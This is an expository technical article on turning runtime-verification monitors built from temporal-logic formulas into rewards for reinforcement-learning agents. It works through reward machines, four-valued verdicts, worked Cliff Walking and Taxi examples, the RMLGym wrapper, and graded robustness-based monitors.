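# Runtime Monitors as a Source of Reward in Reinforcement Learning

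## Reward functions, traces and runtime monitors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Runtime verification is a branch of computer science that checks a running system against a formally stated requirement. It uses a monitor, a small program that reads the record of a run one step at a time and reports after each step whether the requirement holds so far. A designer can attach a monitor to a learning agent and turn its reports into the agent's rewards, though it is more common to write a reward formula by hand.

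### The learning problem

The standard model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) writes as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is the set of environment states, and A is the set of actions available to the agent. The function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) gives the reward for that step. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. "Markov" means that p and r do not depend on anything before the current step.

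At each step the agent observes the state and picks an action according to its policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in every state. The next state and a reward come back, and the loop repeats. The agent's aim is a policy that maximises the expected discounted return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the thirteenth step adds only about 0.28 to the return, so the agent does better by getting there sooner.

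Someone has to program r. This predefined reward function is usually a formula or a few lines of code that turn the latest state, action and next state into a number. The agent ordinarily has no access to that code and receives only the number after it acts. As Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) complain in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, the number carries no information about why it was given.

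The Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking*, a small test environment, has a typical reward function of this kind. The agent moves on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step earns a reward of −1, except that a step onto the cliff earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The episode (one run from beginning to end) finishes only at the goal. The shortest safe route takes 13 moves, for an undiscounted return of −13. A fall on the first move, followed by the same route, gives −113. Computing the reward requires no memory, because the latest step is enough to tell whether the agent has just fallen.

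Now suppose the designer wants the agent to visit cell A before cell B. It would be natural to reward the step into B only if the agent has already been to A. But two runs can enter B from the same neighbouring cell by the same move when only one of them has passed through A. The triple (s, a, s′) is identical in both, so a predefined function has to give both the same reward. Separate rewards for A and B do not solve the problem, since the agent could collect them in the wrong order or go back to A for more. Toro Icarte and colleagues use an office version of the problem, in which a robot earns 1 for reaching the office if it has picked up coffee on the way and 0 otherwise.

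Even the cliff example raises the difficulty if agents should receive a bonus at the goal only when they have never fallen. After a fall, the agent returns to the start cell, where its position is the same as that of an agent that has just begun.

An old fix is to enlarge the state. With one extra bit that records whether the agent has been to A, a memoryless reward can distinguish entering B after visiting A from entering B without having done so. The problem therefore comes from combining a memoryless reward with a state that omits the relevant past, and a careful programmer can fix it by hand. In *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues observe that this takes careful engineering, and they instead derive the extra memory automatically from a formula.

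*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid whose states are plain coordinates. Four policies are acceptable (always left, always right, always up, always down), and no reward function makes exactly those four better than all the rest. The reason is easier to see in a case with two states and two actions, where the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the forbidden policies that use one action everywhere are optimal too.

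The problem also arises outside contrived cases. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states, some of the sets were inexpressible under nearly every setting they tried. They also gave a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) procedure that, for a known, finite environment, finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. Many tasks can still be expressed this way, and for those a predefined reward function is enough.

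### Runtime verification

Runtime verification starts from the history of a run. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines the field as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) divides the work into three steps: specify the behaviour, generate a monitor from the specification, and connect the monitor to the system. The third step, instrumentation, adds code that records what the system does.

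The raw record rarely uses the same terms as the requirement. In the cliff grid, the record consists of cell numbers and moves, whereas the requirement mentions a cliff and a goal. A labelling function L translates between them by mapping each step (s, a, s′) to the set of basic facts that are true at that step, such as {goal}, {cliff} or the empty set. In the Farama Foundation's grid, an agent that falls is back on the start cell by the next observation, so a labelling function that used only the new cell would miss every fall. It has to use the previous cell and the move as well. The monitor receives only these labels, so it cannot use any fact they omit.

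The trace is the sequence of steps recorded so far. A property is a formal statement that any trace either satisfies or violates. The monitor, built from the property, reads the trace as it grows and returns a verdict after each step. A practical monitor keeps only a short summary of the trace, called the monitor state, and updates it with each new set of labels.

Model checking, the best-known automatic method for proving a system correct in advance, uses a mathematical model of the system to establish whether every possible run satisfies the property. This often means examining an enormous number of states. A runtime monitor instead checks one run at a time and needs no model of the system. However, it covers only the runs it observes, so a thousand runs without a violation do not prove that the next one will satisfy the property.

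This trade-off is often attractive for learning agents. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) notes that many such agents contain neural networks that are hard to analyse, and that a property that held at design time may stop holding as the agent keeps learning.

### A language for properties

Monitors need unambiguous requirements, which are usually written in linear temporal logic. The original form of this logic describes infinite runs, but episodes end, so work on rewards mostly uses LTLf, the variant for finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi examined LTLf in detail in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. A formula combines basic facts using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and operators that refer to other steps of the trace.

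| Operator | Symbol | Holds at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | ○φ | there is a next step, and φ holds there | ○A: the next move leads to A |
| Weak next | ●φ | φ holds at the next step, or the trace ends here | ●¬cliff: the next move, if there is one, avoids the cliff |
| Eventually | ◇φ | φ holds now or at some later step of the trace | ◇goal: the agent reaches the goal |
| Always | □φ | φ holds now and at every later step of the trace | □¬cliff: the agent never steps on the cliff |
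| Until | φ U ψ | ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one | ¬cliff U goal: no cliff until the goal |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. The earlier requirement to reach A before B is written (¬B U A) ∧ ◇B, which means the agent must avoid B until it reaches A, and must reach B at some point.

"Until" requires that its second part eventually happen, so an agent that avoids the cliff but never finds the goal violates ¬cliff U goal. A weaker "until" drops this requirement. Some formulas also change their meaning on finite traces. On an infinite run, □◇charger means that a robot returns to its charger again and again. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace the same pattern requires only that the fact hold at the last step, so one visit at that step is enough.

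### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

While a run is still going on, the verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are not enough. For example, a trace that has avoided the cliff for ten steps satisfies □¬cliff, the property of never stepping on the cliff, but the eleventh step may violate it. Leucker and Schallhart consider it misleading to call such a formula true, and they use a third value, "inconclusive". Four verdicts are more informative because they also record whether the property would hold if the run stopped now. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) defines them through the possible continuations of the trace. Let π be the trace so far and φ the property.

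- Permanently true: π satisfies φ, and so does every continuation of π.
- Temporarily true: π satisfies φ, but at least one continuation violates it.
- Temporarily false: π violates φ, but at least one continuation satisfies it.
- Permanently false: π violates φ, and so does every continuation of π.

Exactly one of these verdicts applies to any trace. A permanent verdict never changes, because its definition covers every possible continuation of the trace, while a temporary verdict can change at any step. If the run ends while the verdict is temporary, the property counts as satisfied or violated according to the trace as it stands.

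A smaller grid illustrates the verdicts on ¬cliff U goal. It has two rows of four cells, with start, cliff, cliff and goal along the bottom. One agent goes round the cliff. The other steps down too early and lands on the cliff, goes back to the start and then takes the safe route.

| Step | Successful run | Verdict | Failed run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | temporarily false | start | temporarily false |
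| 1 | up | temporarily false | up | temporarily false |
| 2 | right | temporarily false | right | temporarily false |
| 3 | right | temporarily false | down, onto the cliff | permanently false |
| 4 | right | temporarily false | up, from the start | permanently false |
| 5 | down, onto the goal | permanently true | right | permanently false |
| 6 | | | right | permanently false |
| 7 | | | right | permanently false |
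| 8 | | | down, onto the goal | permanently false |

At the start, neither agent has reached the goal, so the property does not yet hold but still could. This remains true through step 4 of the successful run. At step 5, the agent reaches the goal without having entered a cliff. The formula sets no condition on later steps, so the property holds however the run continues.

In the failed run, the verdict becomes final at step 3 because the formula excludes reaching the goal after a cliff step. Reaching the goal at step 8 therefore doesn't change the verdict. An agent that stayed in the top row until time ran out would finish on "temporarily false", which would also count as a violation.

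The monitor never returns "temporarily true" for this property, but it does so for □¬cliff as long as the agent stays off the cliff.

The continuations in the definition include every possible sequence of labels, even those the environment cannot produce. If a wall enclosed the goal, the verdict on ¬cliff U goal would remain "temporarily false" although no run could succeed. This is a drawback of doing without a model of the environment.

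To compute the verdicts, a program first translates the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one to another as it reads labels. Some states are marked as accepting, which means that the trace so far satisfies the formula. De Masellis and co-authors proved that one such automaton suffices for all four verdicts. Each state gets its verdict in advance, based on whether it is accepting and whether a state of the opposite kind is reachable from it. The monitor then only has to track the automaton's current state, without searching through continuations at every step. For ¬cliff U goal, three states are enough: neither goal nor cliff so far, goal reached first, and cliff touched first.

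### Three uses of a monitor

Some monitors report on a learning agent without affecting how it learns. Those designed by Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho estimate how well an agent has learned its environment, how far its policy is from the best one and how much longer learning will take. In their example, an invented scheduler for police night patrols, the monitor reports when the uncertainty in the agent's estimates has fallen below a set threshold.

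A monitor can also stop an action before it takes effect. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor checks each of an AI agent's calls to outside tools before the call runs.

The third use, and the subject from here on, is to supply rewards. After every step, the monitor updates its verdict and sends the agent a number attached to that verdict as its reward, either alone or added to a predefined one. The paper on transducers traces rewards based on temporal logic to work by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in 1996. According to *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025), such rewards need less manual engineering and are easier for people to read and maintain. The same paper warns that a plain true-or-false reading of a formula tends to produce sparse rewards, with feedback often arriving only once the whole task is done.

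Mistakes in a monitor also have more serious consequences when it supplies rewards. A faulty property or label in a monitor that only reports leads to a wrong report, but when the monitor supplies rewards, the agent trains on the fault and may learn to do whatever the faulty version rewards.

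## How a monitor's verdict becomes a reward at each step

### One number for each verdict

De Giacomo and colleagues define a monitoring reward as a property with a number attached to each of its four possible verdicts. They write it as ⟨φ, r, c, s, f⟩, where φ is the property and the agent receives r (reward) when φ is temporarily true, c (cost) when it is temporarily false, s (success) when it is permanently true, and f (failure) when it is permanently false. These letters are unrelated to the r and s of the Markov decision process. Normally r and s are zero or positive, and c and f are zero or negative. If a designer uses several monitoring rewards at once, the agent receives their sum.

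The proposed tuple for cliff walking is ⟨¬cliff U goal, 0, −1, +1, −100⟩. The table shows the rewards it gives for the two runs in the two-row grid described earlier, next to the usual hand-written reward of −1 per step and −100 for a fall. In the failed run, the agent hits the cliff at step 3, restarts and then walks safely to the goal.

| Step | Successful run, monitor | Successful run, hand-written | Failed run, monitor | Failed run, hand-written |
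|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −100 | −100 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −100 | −1 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | −100 | −1 |
| 6 | | | −100 | −1 |
| 7 | | | −100 | −1 |
| 8 | | | −100 | −1 |
| Total | −3 | −5 | −602 | −107 |

On the successful run, the two schemes differ only at the goal, and both favour shorter safe routes. On the failed run, they differ greatly. A permanent verdict never changes, so the agent receives the same reward at every later step until the episode ends. One fall therefore brings a total penalty of 600 here.

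De Giacomo and colleagues describe cliff walking as a task in which a fall ends the run. In that version, the failed run stops at step 3 and both schemes give −102. The Farama Foundation's version sends the agent back to the start, so the same specification gives −100 at every step after the fall. A designer therefore has to know when episodes end before choosing the reward values. If an episode always lasted 20 steps, an agent that reached the goal at step 5 would receive +1 at every step from 5 to 20, for a total of 16.

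When a monitor repeats the reward for a permanent verdict at every remaining step and all episodes have the same length, the total reward is known as soon as the verdict becomes permanent. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest using this to guide learning. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* repeats the reward for safety properties, so that after a violation the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the trace. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that runs a red light should not be able to return to a positive total by driving well afterward.

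### A penalty that never arrives

Sometimes the designer wants to charge for each mistake once, and this is easy to get wrong. One of De Giacomo and colleagues' own examples does so. In the Taxi environment, the agent picks up a passenger at one location and drops them off at another. The hand-written reward is +20 for a correct drop-off, −1 for every time step and −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off. Their translation uses two monitoring rewards:

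- ⟨◇(pickup ∧ ◇dropoff), 0, −1, +20, 0⟩
- ⟨◇bad, −10, 0, 0, 0⟩, where "bad" means an illegal action

The first works as intended, provided that the episode ends at the drop-off. The second always gives a reward of 0. Before any illegal action, ◇bad is temporarily false, which gives 0. After the first illegal action, ◇bad is permanently true by the paper's definitions, because nothing that happens later can undo the action, and that verdict also gives 0. The −10 is assigned to "temporarily true", a verdict this property never receives.

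If the −10 is moved to "permanently true", the agent loses 10 at every step after its first mistake. The designer needs a property that becomes true at an illegal action and false again afterwards. LTLf can express this with the abbreviation "last", defined as ●false. ●false means that false holds at the next step if there is one, so "last" is true only at the final step of a trace. The formula ◇(bad ∧ last) therefore means "the latest action was illegal". It is temporarily true right after an illegal action and temporarily false after any other. The table shows all three versions on a short run.

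| Step | Action | ◇bad as published | ◇bad with −10 for "permanently true" | ◇(bad ∧ last) with −10 for "temporarily true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | illegal pick-up | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | drive | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 4 | legal pick-up | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 5 | drive | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 6 | correct drop-off | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | −50 | −10 |

The other monitoring reward adds −1 at each of the first five steps and +20 at the last, so the repaired pair gives 5 for the whole run and the published pair gives 15. An agent trained on the published pair would lose only a time step for each illegal action.

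The repaired version uses a negative number where the convention is to use a positive one. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that negating the formula and swapping the numbers for "true" and "false" leaves every reward unchanged. The designer can therefore write ⟨¬◇(bad ∧ last), 0, −10, 0, 0⟩, which gives a reward of −10 when "the latest action was legal" is temporarily false.

In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues use the same device to avoid giving a reward twice. Their robot gets a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office. The formula requires that, once the robot has the coffee, it is at the office only at the final step of the trace. A second visit gets no reward because the first visit is no longer at the final step.

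### From a formula to an ordinary learning problem

A program can carry out the whole route from formula to reward. It builds the formula's automaton with a verdict for each state, as before, and then replaces each verdict with its number. For ¬cliff U goal, the result is a three-state machine that reads labels and puts out rewards:

| Monitor state | Label read | Next monitor state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
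| undecided | neither | undecided | −1 |
| undecided | goal | succeeded | +1 |
| undecided | cliff | failed | −100 |
| succeeded | anything | succeeded | +1 |
| failed | anything | failed | −100 |

This is a Mealy machine because it attaches its output to transitions, whereas a Moore machine attaches its output to the state it has just entered. Both can express the same things, but a Mealy machine sometimes needs fewer states and never needs more, which is why De Giacomo and colleagues use them.

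The last step joins the machine to the environment. Write u for the monitor state, δ for the "next monitor state" column and ρ for the "reward" column. The product process is a new Markov decision process whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩, with

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

r′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = ρ(u, L(s, a, s′))

The environment moves as before, and the monitor state updates with each step. The full cliff grid has 48 cells and the monitor has 3 states, which gives 48 × 3 = 144 pairs of cell and monitor state. For example, the cell above the start now appears in one pair for an agent that has never fallen and in another for an agent that has.

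Past events can affect future rewards only through the monitor's state, u. Once u is included in the agent's state, the reward depends only on the latest step, and the problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy earns the same expected return in this product process as in the original environment with the machine attached. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* also proves that a policy can be optimal with no memory beyond the current environment state and u.

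Standard algorithms then apply without modification. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate q of the return that follows each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken a little towards "reward now, plus γ times the best estimate at the next state". With a monitor, the only change is that the estimates are for pairs:

q(⟨s, u⟩, a) ← q(⟨s, u⟩, a) + α [reward + γ max q(⟨s′, u′⟩, a′) − q(⟨s, u⟩, a)]

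Here α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The monitor runs alongside the simulator, so there is no need to build the product process in advance. The agent needs neither the formula nor the transition probabilities.

The agent needs to observe the monitor's state, u, as well as its own grid cell. If it observed only the cell, it would get −1 for a move on one occasion and −100 for the same move on another, with no way to tell the two situations apart. Donnelly and colleagues point out that rewards then look random to the agent even when the monitor is deterministic.

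### Reward machines

The table for the cliff property is a reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced independently of any logic. Given a set of basic facts P, they define a reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the initial state, and F is a set of terminal states. The function δᵤ gives the next machine state for each current machine state and set of true facts. The function δᵣ assigns each machine state a reward function over (s, a, s′).

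The general definition of a reward machine allows more than a monitoring reward does. The agent's reward can depend on speed while the machine is in one state and on distance while it is in another. A machine that outputs only a number at each transition is called a simple reward machine.

In a coffee delivery task, for example, the reward machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up coffee. From u₁, it moves to a terminal state with a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the office. If the robot steps on a decoration at any point, the machine moves to a terminal state with a reward of 0. Terminal states end the episode, so the robot can't collect the reward repeatedly.

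People can draw reward machines by hand, but Camacho and colleagues propose them mainly as a common target for translating many formal languages, each of which would otherwise need its own learning algorithm. LTLf, logics that refer to the past, regular expressions, and parts of the specification language TLA+ and the agent programming language Golog all translate into finite automata. Adding rewards to the automaton gives a reward machine. A designer can write one requirement as a regular expression and another in LTLf, then combine them.

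The translation also works in the other direction. De Giacomo and colleagues show how to describe any simple reward machine with a set of formulas, one for each state. This requires LDLf, which extends LTLf with regular expressions. The two approaches therefore differ in practice mainly in where the machine comes from. In both cases the machine has a finite number of states, so it can't represent some tasks. For example, no reward machine can check that an agent has visited B exactly as often as A when the number of visits has no upper limit.

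Toro Icarte and colleagues use this format mainly because the agent can read it. Q-learning for reward machines uses each real step to update the estimates for every machine state. Suppose an agent that has already fallen walks along the top row of the cliff grid. The algorithm also looks up the reward the machine would have given for the same move if the agent had not fallen, and learns from that too. It could not do this if it received only a single number from an opaque reward function.

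### How large the machine becomes

Each extra monitor state increases the number of pairs the agent has to learn about. De Giacomo and colleagues showed that separate automata for the four verdicts would differ only in which states they accept, so a single automaton can track all four. Assigning a reward to each of the four verdicts therefore takes no more monitor states than assigning a reward to just one.

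If a monitor tracks several properties at once, and their automata have m₁, m₂, … states, the combined machine has up to m₁ × m₂ × … states. The paper on monitoring rewards reduces this number by first adding up the rewards and then minimising the machine, which merges any two states that lead to the same rewards whatever happens next.

The paper shows how many states merging can save, using a task with n facts, pictured here as lights. At each step the agent switches one light on or off, and at step i it earns 1 if light i is the only one on. An automaton for the i-th property has to count to i, which takes at least about i states. Multiplying the automata gives on the order of 1 × 2 × … × n = n! states, or 3,628,800 for ten lights. But the total reward depends only on the step number and the current lights, so the merged machine is a single counter with about n states. The paper also proves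 that merging never increases the size.

The n! figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage. All the automata count the same steps, so most of those combinations could never occur, and a program that built only the possible ones would find roughly 2n. The formulas in the proof also lack "last", so as printed, each would keep giving a reward after it first came true, whereas the proof counts that reward once. Taken literally, the formulas still give the merged machine an advantage, because separate automata must record which lights succeeded, up to 2ⁿ combinations, while the merged machine needs only the step number and how many succeeded, or about n²/2 combinations.

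Merging the monitors into one machine hides which property each reward came from. To find out why an agent lost 10 points, someone would have to rerun the separate monitors on the recorded trace.

A single formula can also produce a huge machine, so a short specification doesn't guarantee a small learning problem. De Giacomo and colleagues give a family of tasks in which the agent performs sequences of n actions and, on a command, has to repeat one it has done before. The length of the formula grows with n², but the machine has to record which sequences have already occurred. With two actions and n = 5, there are 32 possible sequences and therefore 2³² subsets that could have occurred, more than four billion. Such cases are extreme, and the formulas for cliff walking and Taxi give machines with a handful of states.

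### One training step in RMLGym

*RMLGym* (Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) connects an existing runtime verification tool to OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of learning environments. Every Gym environment has a `step()` function, which takes an action and returns an observation, a reward, a flag marking the end of the episode and some extra information. RMLGym replaces this function with its own version. The learning algorithm doesn't need to change, because it calls `step()` without depending on what happens inside.

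A configuration file tells RMLGym where to find the monitor and which parts of the observation to send to it. In the authors' example the environment is Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The file lists the cart's position (entry 0 of the observation) and the pole's angle (entry 2). It also contains a reward table:

| Verdict in RMLGym | Name used here | Reward |
|---|---|---|
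| true | permanently true | 1 |
| currently true | temporarily true | 0 |
| currently false | temporarily false | 0 |
| false | permanently false | −1 |

One training step then goes as follows.

1. The learning algorithm picks an action and calls `step()`.
2. The original environment carries out the action and produces a new observation.
3. RMLGym extracts the listed values and passes them to a function called `monitor_reward()`.
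4. That function packs them into an event, such as `{"pos": 0.03, "angle": 0.05}`, sends it to the monitor over a network connection and waits.
5. The monitor, a separate program, updates its state and returns a verdict.
6. `monitor_reward()` looks up the verdict in the table.
7. `step()` returns the observation together with this number as the reward.

Suppose the property is that the pole never tips over. With this table, the agent receives 0 for each step the pole stays up and −1 when it falls. If the episode ends at the fall, every run with a fall has an undiscounted total of −1, whether the pole fell after ten steps or a hundred. Only discounting makes a late fall better than an early one. De Giacomo and colleagues model the same environment with ⟨□¬failure, +1, 0, 0, 0⟩, which gives +1 for every step the pole stays up, so from the start the agent can increase its total by keeping the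 pole up longer.

The observation in step 7 does not include the monitor state, so RMLGym has the hidden-state problem that Donnelly and colleagues described. Their later version sends the monitor state back with the verdict and adds it to the agent's observation.

Gómez-Ruiz, Donzé and Dang use the same kind of wrapper in a newer tool, *RLRom*. They add weighted monitor values to the environment's existing reward and can also append them to the observation. They warn that history-dependent rewards easily violate the Markov assumption, so in their early experiments they used only formulas that cover the current step or a short stretch of time.

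### What a monitor changes, and what it leaves alone

Unniyankal and colleagues contrast their approach with "predefined reward functions", but the designer also fixes a monitor's formula and reward table before training begins. The difference is that with a monitor, the designer states what should happen over a whole run, and a program derives the reward for each step.

The same program derives the memory that a programmer would otherwise add by hand. This is a small convenience for a single bit, such as a record of past falls, but it matters more for a task with several stages and exceptions, where a programmer can easily forget a case.

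Monitors are also easier to inspect. A finite machine has a list of states and transitions that a person can read and a program can search. A simple check would catch the Taxi mistake. No state in the automaton for ◇bad has the verdict "temporarily true", so a tool could warn that the −10 is unreachable. A short reward function in ordinary code is readable too, but there is no comparable routine check for code in general. The Taxi mistake was still published, so such checks help only if someone runs them.

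To the agent, a monitor's reward is the same kind of thing as any other reward. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that monitors can reproduce any Markov reward function R(s, a). For each state and action, the designer writes the formula ◇(s ∧ a ∧ last), meaning "the latest step was action a in state s", and gives a reward of R(s, a) when it is true. After merging, the machine has a single state, because the reward depends only on the latest step. The cliff grid would need 192 such formulas, one for each combination of its 48 cells and 4 actions, so the proof shows what is possible but isn't a practical way to write a specification. In practice, some monitors do little more than compute a Markov reward. For their pendulum experiment, Unniyankal and colleagues describe a reward of +1 whenever the angle is within 0.5 radians of vertical and −1 otherwise, which one line of ordinary code could compute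 from the current angle.

The product process has an ordinary reward function, r′, which a programmer could write by hand. For cliff walking with episodes that end at the goal, the function needs one bit, called "fallen", and three rules: return −100 if the agent has fallen now or earlier, otherwise +1 at the goal, otherwise −1. An agent trained with this code would receive the same rewards as one trained with the monitor, and if it also observed the bit, it would face the same learning problem.

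Someone still has to write the labelling function by hand or, in RMLGym, list the right entries of the observation. If the configuration file listed entry 3 instead of entry 2, the monitor would base its verdict on how fast the pole was turning, as if that were the pole's angle.

The designer also still has to choose the reward values, because the formula doesn't specify them. In the full cliff grid, if a fall ends the episode and rewards are not discounted, the safe route takes 13 moves and earns −11 (twelve rewards of −1, then +1). This is better than falling if the reward for a fall is −100. But if the designer changes that reward to −5 and leaves the property unchanged, the best policy is to step off the cliff on the first move, even though the monitor would correctly report that the property is permanently false.

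## How monitors grade the degree to which a property is met

A monitor that assigns one number to each verdict gives no information about progress while the verdict stays the same. If the reward for ◇goal on the cliff grid is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 until then, the agent earns 0 whether it is one cell from the goal or eleven. If it picks among the four moves at random, the chance that its first 13 moves form the shortest safe route is one in 4¹³, or about one in 67 million. Longer routes also reach the goal, so the overall chance of success is higher, but the agent has no reward to learn from until it first succeeds. Graded monitors report how close a property is to holding, so the agent can earn more as it gets closer.

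### Robustness in signal temporal logic

One widely used way of grading comes from the testing of cars, robots and other physical systems, where engineers write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL). Its basic facts are inequalities over measured quantities, and its operators carry time limits. For example, □[0,100](v < 10) requires the speed v to stay below 10 from time 0 to time 100. Besides being true or false, an STL formula has a robustness value, written ρ, which measures how far the signal is from the boundary between satisfying and violating it. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, build it up from the parts of the formula:

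| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) > 0 | f(x) at time t |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ) at time t |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) at time t |
| □[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ) from time t + a to t + b |
| ◇[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ) from time t + a to t + b |

Suppose a car's speed v at four moments is 4, 7, 9 and 6. The condition v < 10 has the value 10 − v, which gives 6, 3, 1 and 4. "Always below 10" gets the minimum, 1, because the condition must hold even at the worst moment. "Below 10 at some point" gets the maximum, 6. A positive value means the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative value means it doesn't. The size of this value, called the robustness, shows the margin. "Always below 10" has a robustness of 1, so every speed could rise by anything less than 1 without breaking the limit.

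The computed value can understate this margin but never overstates it, according to *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016). In an extreme case, no change to x can make "x > 0 or x ≤ 0" false, but the rules give it a robustness of only 0.1 at x = 0.1.

Differing units are a bigger problem when robustness serves as a reward. A minimum compares its inputs without converting units, so if one requirement is in metres and another in radians, the one with the smaller numbers tends to determine the result. If a cart is 2 metres inside its limit and its pole is 0.05 radians inside its own, the robustness is 0.05, and it stays at 0.05 if the cart moves a metre closer to its limit.

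### Why early methods had to wait

The robustness of □[0,100](v < 10) at time 0 depends on speeds up to time 100, so a monitor cannot compute it at time 40. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore compute an interval that contains every robustness value the finished run could still have. If a car's speed can only lie between 0 and 30, the interval starts as −20 to 10. Once the car has reached a speed of 9, the interval narrows to −20 to 1. A negative upper end means a violation is certain. In most of their experiments, stopping simulations as soon as the outcome was certain saved 10–20% of the simulation time.

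An agent needs one number at every step, but many early methods gave none until they could compute the exact value. According to *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, the method of Li, Vasile and Belta (2017) required the whole trace, so feedback arrived only at the end. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019) instead computed robustness over a window of limited length.

A window makes the reward depend on several past states, which brings back the problem of hidden history. The usual remedy is to add those states to the agent's observations. In the cliff grid, where each cell leads to at most four others, a window of five cells allows up to 48 × 4⁴ = 12,288 histories, and a window of ten up to 12.6 million. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, call this approach intractable for properties that span a long time.

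### Running minima and maxima

The quantitative reward monitor in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, by Omar Adalat and Francesco Belardinelli, avoids both the wait and the window by evaluating the formula on the trace so far. To do this, it stores a few numbers in place of past states. For □φ, it stores the minimum value of φ so far, which is also the upper end of the STL interval. For ◇φ, it stores the maximum so far, which is the lower end.

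The formulas are those of LTLf, but each basic fact has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. The labelling function supplies these values. The designer has to put every fact on this same scale, which also solves the problem of facts measured in different units. "Not φ" has the value 1 minus the value of φ, while "and", "always" and "eventually" use minima and maxima as in STL, but without time limits.

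Choosing a good scale can be difficult. Adalat and Belardinelli kept yes-or-no facts for the cliff-walking task because grading by distance to the goal gave high rewards to cells next to the cliff, which encouraged the agent to explore there.

The monitor is a tuple ⟨Q, q₀, δ_q, V, δ_v, δ_r⟩. Q is a finite set of machine states, q₀ is the initial state, and δ_q gives the next state. V is a set of registers, each holding one number, and δ_v updates them after every step. The reward δ_r is the number in the reward register multiplied by a weight the designer attaches to the property.

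A program builds the monitor from the inside of the formula outwards. It makes a small monitor for each fact and adds registers whenever an operator joins the parts. For □(p ∧ q) it creates a register for p, one for q, one for the smaller of the two, and one for the minimum of that third register so far. The last of these is the reward register. The main update rules are:

| Formula | Starting value | Value after each step |
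|---|---|---|
| p, inside a temporal operator | p in the initial state | the latest value of p |
| ¬φ | 1 − φ | 1 − φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | min(φ, ψ) | min(φ, ψ) |
| □φ | 1 | min(old value, φ) |
| ◇φ | 0 | max(old value, φ) |
| φ U ψ | 0 | max(old value, min(lowest φ so far, highest ψ so far)) |

The combinations ◇□φ and □◇φ are exceptions because, on a finite trace, both depend only on the last step. The register therefore holds the latest value of φ.

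The number of machine states grows only linearly with the length of the formula. A fact needs at most two states, and every monitor is a chain that ends in a loop of one or two states. When an operator joins two monitors, they move along their chains in lockstep, so most pairs of states never occur. The machine moves from state to state without reading any labels, so almost all the information about the run is in the registers rather than the state. It is therefore misleading to compare its state count with those of the automata described earlier, many of which have far more states.

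The paper's correctness theorem states that the reward register always equals the formula's value on the trace. "The trace" must mean the run so far, evaluated from its first step, because a running minimum cannot include steps that haven't happened. The proof is by induction, since the values of facts are correct by definition and each operator's register applies that operator's rule to parts whose values are already correct.

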